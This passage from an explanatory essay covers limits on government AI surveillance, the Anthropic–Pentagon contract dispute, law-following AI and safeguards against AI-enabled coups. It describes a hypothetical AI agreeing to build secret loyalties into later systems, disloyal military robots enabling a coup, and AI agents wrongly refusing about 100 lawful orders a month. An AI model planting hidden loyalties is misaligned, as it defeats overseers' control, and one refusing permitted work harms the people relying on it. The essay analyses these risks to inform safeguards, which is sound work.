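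The Act, including its ban, does not apply to AI used only for national security or military purposes, so a modern Stasi could claim to be exempt. Police may also search recorded video afterward. The Act classes such searches as "high-risk", which adds duties but does not ban them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

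The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably doesn't cover Robodebt's averaging, Russia's draft register, or many of the alerts in Xinjiang. A law about AI does little to stop a government that can do the same harm with an ordinary database.

Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a ministry may face lower fines than the company that sells it software.

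The EU can add to the AI Act's list of banned practices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law came into force in July 2026. Its ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on December 2. The same law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which shows how easily legislators can also loosen the Act.

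### Separate databases and deletion dates

Keeping databases apart limits what any one office can learn. A tax office knows someone's income and a hospital knows their illnesses, but neither can see both. In the United States a judge used tax privacy law to stop the IRS from sending more addresses to immigration officers. But the files still exist, and AI makes them easier to match. Giving people a different identification number in each database would slow the matching, but a name and date of birth are often enough to find someone.

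Google made a stronger separation in July 2025 by moving the location histories of hundreds of millions of people from its own servers to their devices. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google says it can no longer tell police which phones were near a crime. Police can still get a warrant to search one person's phone, but they have to obtain phones one at a time, which restores much of the old practical limit. They may turn to other companies that hold location data.

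Deletion deadlines limit how far back anyone can search. If phone companies deleted location records after 30 days instead of five years, a government that suddenly wanted them would get about a sixtieth as many. East Germany's secret police had a similar limit by accident, because they had to reuse their tapes.

A deletion law has to cover copies, as the survival of Dutch registration lists after the war showed, and also anything software has derived from the data. Otherwise, an agency could delete a year of a person's messages on time and keep an AI summary of whom the person met and what they planned.

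Deleting records can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Australians needed old payslips to disprove debts alleged under Robodebt, and the Stasi destroyed files that might have shown what its officers had done. A sensible law would require agencies to delete records about the public sooner than logs showing which officials searched them.

### Warrants for bulk analysis

An ordinary warrant names a suspect or a place to search. A "geofence" warrant tells a company to identify the phones that were near a crime, when police have no suspect. In *Chatrie*, a man with a gun had stolen $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, and the police had run out of leads. Their warrant to Google had three steps:

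1. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including outside that area.
3. Police narrowed the list to three, and Google gave them the names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan repeated in the majority opinion that following people used to be difficult and costly. But the justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was valid, so it is still unclear how police may search many innocent people's data to find one guilty person.

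A warrant requirement makes officers justify a search to a judge, but it does not necessarily keep searches rare. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Language models can draft applications in seconds, so judges could approve many more with less time to read each.

*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. Officers would have to save them for the cases that mattered most, as they did when each search or seizure took a team of agents. The cap would need to count people as well as warrants, since one geofence warrant can cover 19 people or 19,000. It would also need to cover searches of data that an agency already holds, or police could collect a database under one warrant and let AI search it indefinitely.

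### Data that agencies buy

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concern data that police demanded from a company. Agencies can also buy location records, browsing histories and other personal data from brokers, and they have argued that they do not need a warrant to do so because anyone else could buy the same data. Ball reports that US federal agencies legally buy such datasets in bulk.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying several kinds of data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Schneier thinks governments could prohibit mass spying but doubts they will, since they have not limited mass surveillance.

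Even a complete ban on police purchases of data would leave a gap if a contractor could buy the data, analyze it and sell the police a list of names. Limits on what companies may collect or sell would close that gap. Such limits would also affect advertisers and app makers, who would oppose them much more strongly than a rule that applied only to the police.

### Which safeguards would survive a hostile government

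In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, Ferguson (2022) proposes judging police technology by assuming that a tyrant will one day control it. Most of these safeguards do badly on that test.

| Safeguard | If officials ignore the law | If a new government repeals it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | The software still works, so someone has to catch them | The use can begin the next day |
| Separate databases | They can copy and match the files | It can order a merger |
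| Deletion dates | They can keep secret copies | It can keep new records but not recover old ones |
| Warrants and caps | They can search whatever they already hold | It can search everything, including past records |
| Ban on buying data | They can buy through a contractor | It can buy or seize whatever companies hold |
| Data kept only on people's devices | They have to obtain the devices or break into them | It has to build a way to collect the data |

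Deleting data and keeping it on people's own devices protect people best, because a new government cannot recover records that no longer exist. Even these measures mostly just delay surveillance. If a new government ordered phone companies to keep everything, it would have a year's worth of records after a year. The delay could still help people leave the country or organize against the government, and Russia's register shows that building a new system can take years.

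The other laws are useful against governments that still obey courts, which include most of those that will ever use these tools. Bans and warrants can also slow the construction of systems that a worse government would inherit, such as the cameras and software for live facial recognition.

### The case for and against deliberate inefficiency

These safeguards all deliberately make the government less capable, and that can hurt people who depend on it. Suppose a flood damages 50,000 homes. An agency that could link addresses, tax records and bank accounts could pay every household the next day. If the law kept those records apart, each household would have to apply, and if one in ten failed to complete the form, 5,000 households would get nothing. An agency with linked records can also find people who qualify for a benefit but have never claimed it, and correct a tax bill before anyone has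 to dispute it.

Limits that slow surveillance also protect criminals. Justice Alito warned in 2018 that requiring a warrant for every order to produce documents would obstruct investigations of terrorism, corruption and white-collar crime. The victims of a corrupt official have reason to want the police to read bank records quickly.

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defense of friction in a 1926 dissent. The Supreme Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. Brandeis wrote that the framers of the Constitution had separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that they had accepted friction between the branches to avoid autocracy.

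Brandeis was defending the inefficiency of requiring one official to get an independent official's agreement before acting. Lost files and untrained staff also slow a government down, but at random. They may let a dissident escape, or leave officials unable to return a child to her mother, as happened at the Mexican border in 2018. A warrant requirement can stop an unjustified search and let a justified one go ahead. People can therefore support more checks of this kind without supporting worse record-keeping.

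Legislators can also slow down only the coercive work of government, such as arrests, deportations, fines and seizures. For example, the law could let the relief agency use tax records to pay flood victims but bar it from giving their addresses to immigration officers. That ban would also help the agency reach victims who might not ask for aid if they feared deportation. Similarly, a cap on police searches wouldn't slow down hospitals or schools.

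A law limiting automation has to classify decisions by what they do to someone, because the same agency often both helps and coerces people. Under such a law, the benefits office that ran Robodebt could have used software to compare tax and benefit records and automatically pay people any money they were owed, but an official would have had to see payslips before demanding money back. Tax offices could likewise send refunds at once but take more time before seizing a house.

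The helpful and harmful uses of some government work are harder to separate. A child protection office that links hospital and school records may rescue a child from a violent home, or wrongly take one from a safe home. The law could let the office search the records immediately but require a judge's approval before anyone removed the child, except in emergencies. This would slow the coercive step without delaying the search, but a later government could still use the linked records.

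## AI companies, AI systems and overseers as new checks

American agencies buy people's location and browsing records without a warrant, and Congress has not stopped them. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit by contract what the government could do with such records. It refused to let the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department then excluded the company as a risk to national security.

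In earlier cases, the people who refused were policemen, clerks and, at Vichy, ministers. AI may allow a ruler to replace many such people, but AI companies and the AI systems themselves might refuse instead. Courts, journalists and rights groups could also use AI to watch the government more closely.

### What the Pentagon asked for

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser rules than ordinary customers. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but never for the two disputed purposes. In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on those two purposes.

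On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

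Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally bought records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI's capabilities. He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

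About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The next day the United States attacked Iran with the help of targeting software that used Claude. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. By then the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

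Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Department's reasons in a memo, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes from a later court opinion. Michael cited the refused contract term and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. News reports connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

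### Two courts and two laws

The Department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, DC, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrow military procurement statute | A broader supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one, whatever its intentions |
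| Why did the government act? | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused a term the Department thought essential |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Department installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other models. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act targeted sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

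Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

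The two limits were weaker than the size of the dispute suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Training can make a model itself refuse some requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

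### The June shutdown

A government can also cut off a supplier's customers. On June 12, 2026, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the order did not specify the security concerns behind it. Ten days earlier, Trump had announced a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

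Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) adds that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Neither AP nor Xinhua connects the order with the contract dispute, but the order showed that a company that refuses its government's demands is still exposed to that government's other powers.

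Foreign rulers who rent American AI could also lose access to it. Gunitsky gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and Oracle will run the country's largest AI project under American law. He compares such suppliers to the foreign guards whom rulers have hired since Byzantine times to protect themselves from their own people. Washington could withdraw the service from a repressive government, but it may care more about an ally's oil or airbases than about the ally's dissidents.

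### Should a company have a veto?

Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by CGTN (2026), said that operational control belonged to the government, "not a tech company".

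This argument is strong against a supplier that can switch off software in the middle of a battle, but weaker against one that declines to sell for certain purposes, because the government can buy from another company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not suit them. The preliminary injunction that Lin (2026) issued in March left the Department free not to buy it. If only one company could do the work, though, its refusal would amount to a veto.

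Voters can debate a company's published ban on two broad uses, and Congress can adopt or override it. Neither has that chance if an executive privately objects to one operation, which is what the Department feared. But even a published limit depends on the company's resolve. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, and its next chief executive could drop the other two.

The government's power to punish a refusal needs limits as well. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being labeled a threat. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Henderson is right, other companies may agree in advance to whatever the Department wants, and the public will never hear of a disagreement.

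A more practical objection is that a government may not need the company that refuses it. The Defense Department had other American suppliers. A government that none of them would serve could download an open-weight model, and the best of these are only months behind the leading closed ones. Open-weight models still struggled in Epoch's October test, and a government needs chips and engineers to run them on a large scale. But repression often doesn't require the best model. Software that can transcribe telephone calls and summarize letters would have given the Stasi most of what it lacked, and once an open-weight model can do that well, a refusal by the leading companies offers little protection. Their refusal would matter more for the hardest tasks AI can do, such as finding unknown flaws in a dissident's phone, where a few months' delay might give the phone's maker time to fix them.

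### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also build the refusal into the AI and base it on public law instead of a company's policy. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people who direct them only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. This is more practical than it once was because language models can read statutes and judgments, so programmers do not have to translate each law into code.

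Suppose an immigration official asks an agent to get 50,000 home addresses from tax records after a judge has forbidden such sharing. It might work like this:

1. The agent lists what the order involves: opening tax files, matching names and sending out addresses.
2. It checks each step against the relevant statutes and court orders, and finds the judge's ruling.
3. It declines to use the tax files, cites the ruling and offers to search the immigration agency's own records.
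4. It records the request where an independent inspector can see it.

A clerk who knew the law could do the same, but the official could transfer the clerk and ask someone else. Every copy of the agent would give the same answer.

The hard part is deciding what is lawful when the law is unclear. If the agency's lawyers decide, they may approve whatever their superiors want, as Justice Department lawyers approved the travel ban of January 2017. If the AI company decides, it regains the veto that critics object to. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they are slow, and they disagreed about Anthropic. It might work for the AI to refuse only clearly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a lawyer outside the agency.

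Some refusals would be wrong. Suppose officials give an agency's AI agents 10,000 orders a month, of which 20 are unlawful, and the agents refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. They would stop 19 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so five in six refusals would be mistakes. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each refusal could review them all in about 60 hours, so the errors would be manageable. The reviewer would have to be independent, because if the official who gave the order could override the refusal, it would be no stronger a check than the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the strike on the school in Minab.

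Law-following AI is least useful where the law itself is harmful. In 1941 the occupying authorities ordered Dutch Jews to register, and a law-following system would have sorted the forms unless its designers had told it not to treat the occupier's decrees as law. The same weakness exists in democracies. A law-following model would help the US Defense Department analyze records it had bought legally, although Anthropic's contract prohibited this if it amounted to mass surveillance of Americans. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI to do engineering work and follow any legal instruction, because managers think wider ethical limits would hurt productivity. The AI then agrees to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems because no law forbids it.

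Adding moral rules to the legal ones would close some of these gaps, but the company choosing those rules would again be deciding what the government may do. Law-following AI would at least make a government change the law before acting. That takes time and, unless the new law is secret, warns the people it will affect. A dictator who rules by decree could avoid most of that delay.

Such a ruler could also download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stopped refusing. In a country with working courts, the legislature could require agencies to use only law-following systems. An official who wanted an illegal list of protesters would then have to find engineers willing to prepare a different model, and any of them could report the official. So the proposal would be most effective against officials who break the law in a state that mostly follows it. If the American appeals court's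 ruling means that a supplier can be treated as a security risk for designing its product to withhold some functions, a company that sells law-following AI might be treated as one too. Anthropic's case did not test this, because the Department had asked only for lawful uses.

### Rules, several suppliers and outside inspectors

Forethought proposes a wider set of safeguards to stop a small group from using AI to seize power in a democracy. Developers and governments would publish rules for how AI may be used, including a ban on using government AI to serve partisan interests. Independent teams would test whether models follow the rules, and would examine training data and code for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to prevent even a company's top executives from getting a model without safeguards. Governments would build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive,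 buy military AI from several suppliers, and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Buying military robots from several suppliers makes it less likely that all of them are secretly loyal to someone, but more likely that some are. Suppose each company's robots have a 10% chance of being disloyal. With one supplier, that is the chance that the whole robot army is disloyal. With three independent suppliers providing a third each, the chance that all the robots are disloyal falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third are disloyal rises to 27%. A disloyal third could be enough for a coup if the other robots stayed out of it, so those robots would need clear orders to defend the elected government. If all three companies built on the same open-weight model, their risks would not be independent.

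Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get around one company's refusal, as Hegseth pointed out to Amodei. So buying from more companies protects a government from any one of them, but gives the public less protection from the government. One solution is for the legislature to set the same limits for every supplier. Suppliers could also agree on limits among themselves, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, though only in a personal capacity. But a group of companies that together controlled the most advanced AI would have much more unelected power than Anthropic had in February.

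Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that no leader acting alone could remove technically enforced terms of service or outside oversight, and that safeguards may prevent opportunities to seize power from arising. Anthropic's limits were not technically enforced. If they had been, the Department would have found it harder to break them in secret, but it would also have had more reason to fear that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. A government could reduce that fear by testing in advance which requests a model refuses and by approving every update before installing it.

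None of this prevents a government from adapting an open-weight model in secret. Rules for AI companies would not cover such a project, so inspectors would also need the right to examine the government's own systems. Expertise would not be enough without access, just as members of Congress cannot read the Minab report while the Pentagon withholds it, whatever their technical skill.

### AI for people who watch the government

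AI could also make overseers more competent. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, 2026) describes how the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, began training activists to use AI agents after OpenClaw became popular in January 2026. OpenClaw is free software for running a personal agent with any model the user chooses. Gladstein says dissidents can now do in hours, for $10 or $100, planning and research that used to take weeks and cost $10,000 or more. He is describing his own organization's program and gives no measurements of what the activists achieved.

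Cheap AI help might have let more victims of Robodebt challenge their debts. The government avoided a court ruling by canceling the debts that a tribunal rejected. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. If AI agents had helped 1% of recipients find old payslips and appeal, the tribunal would have received 200 new cases a week, and the government would have found it much harder to settle them quietly. Without AI of its own, the tribunal would have been overwhelmed like the German social courts.

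With AI, reporters could search thousands of contracts for surveillance equipment, and a legislator with two assistants could compare an agency's testimony with its past reports. This works best when records are public or leaked. Feldstein and Joshi write that exposing corruption helped unseat a powerful incumbent in Hungary, and that young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh forced out their leaders. The protesters relied on smartphones and social media, so these examples are weak evidence about AI. Feldstein and Joshi also report that the number of countries with above-average digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, so overseers do not seem to be winning overall.

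Open-weight models help these groups because a dissident can run one without a company reading the messages or closing the account. Gladstein says that by May 2026 a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. Restricting open-weight models to hinder repressive governments would also hurt their opponents, who have less money to train their own. But better software cannot protect an activist from arrest, and police who seize the phone may find a well-organized record of everyone the activist has worked with.

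Journalists and rights groups are also unelected, but they can only publish, sue or persuade. If a newspaper's AI wrongly accuses a minister of taking bribes, the minister can respond or go to court while the minister's department keeps running. But a supplier that withdrew its software could stop the department from working.

Civil servants also act as overseers, because they see abuses from the inside. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that they have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI can merge records about officials that were once kept in separate systems, which makes it possible for illiberal leaders to identify and punish many officials for disloyalty. Nagawa wants governments to update the laws that protect officials' independence.

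Such a law might ban agencies from combining an official's work records with private messages or political donations, and give officials a hearing before an independent body when software flags them for wrongdoing. It should still allow misconduct to be detected, since officials also use their independence to take bribes or block policies that voters chose. One workable rule would let software check what officials do with public money and case files, but not what they think of the government. A clerk's refusal to carry out an unlawful order would still show in the case files, so the law would have to protect such refusals explicitly.

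These protections depend on courts enforcing them. Open-weight models also make them easier to evade, because a minister's aides could analyze staff emails on a laptop without any company's help. If the minister then dismissed 50 officials, they could demand reasons and ask a judge to examine the evidence, but officials whom AI had already replaced would no longer be there to object.
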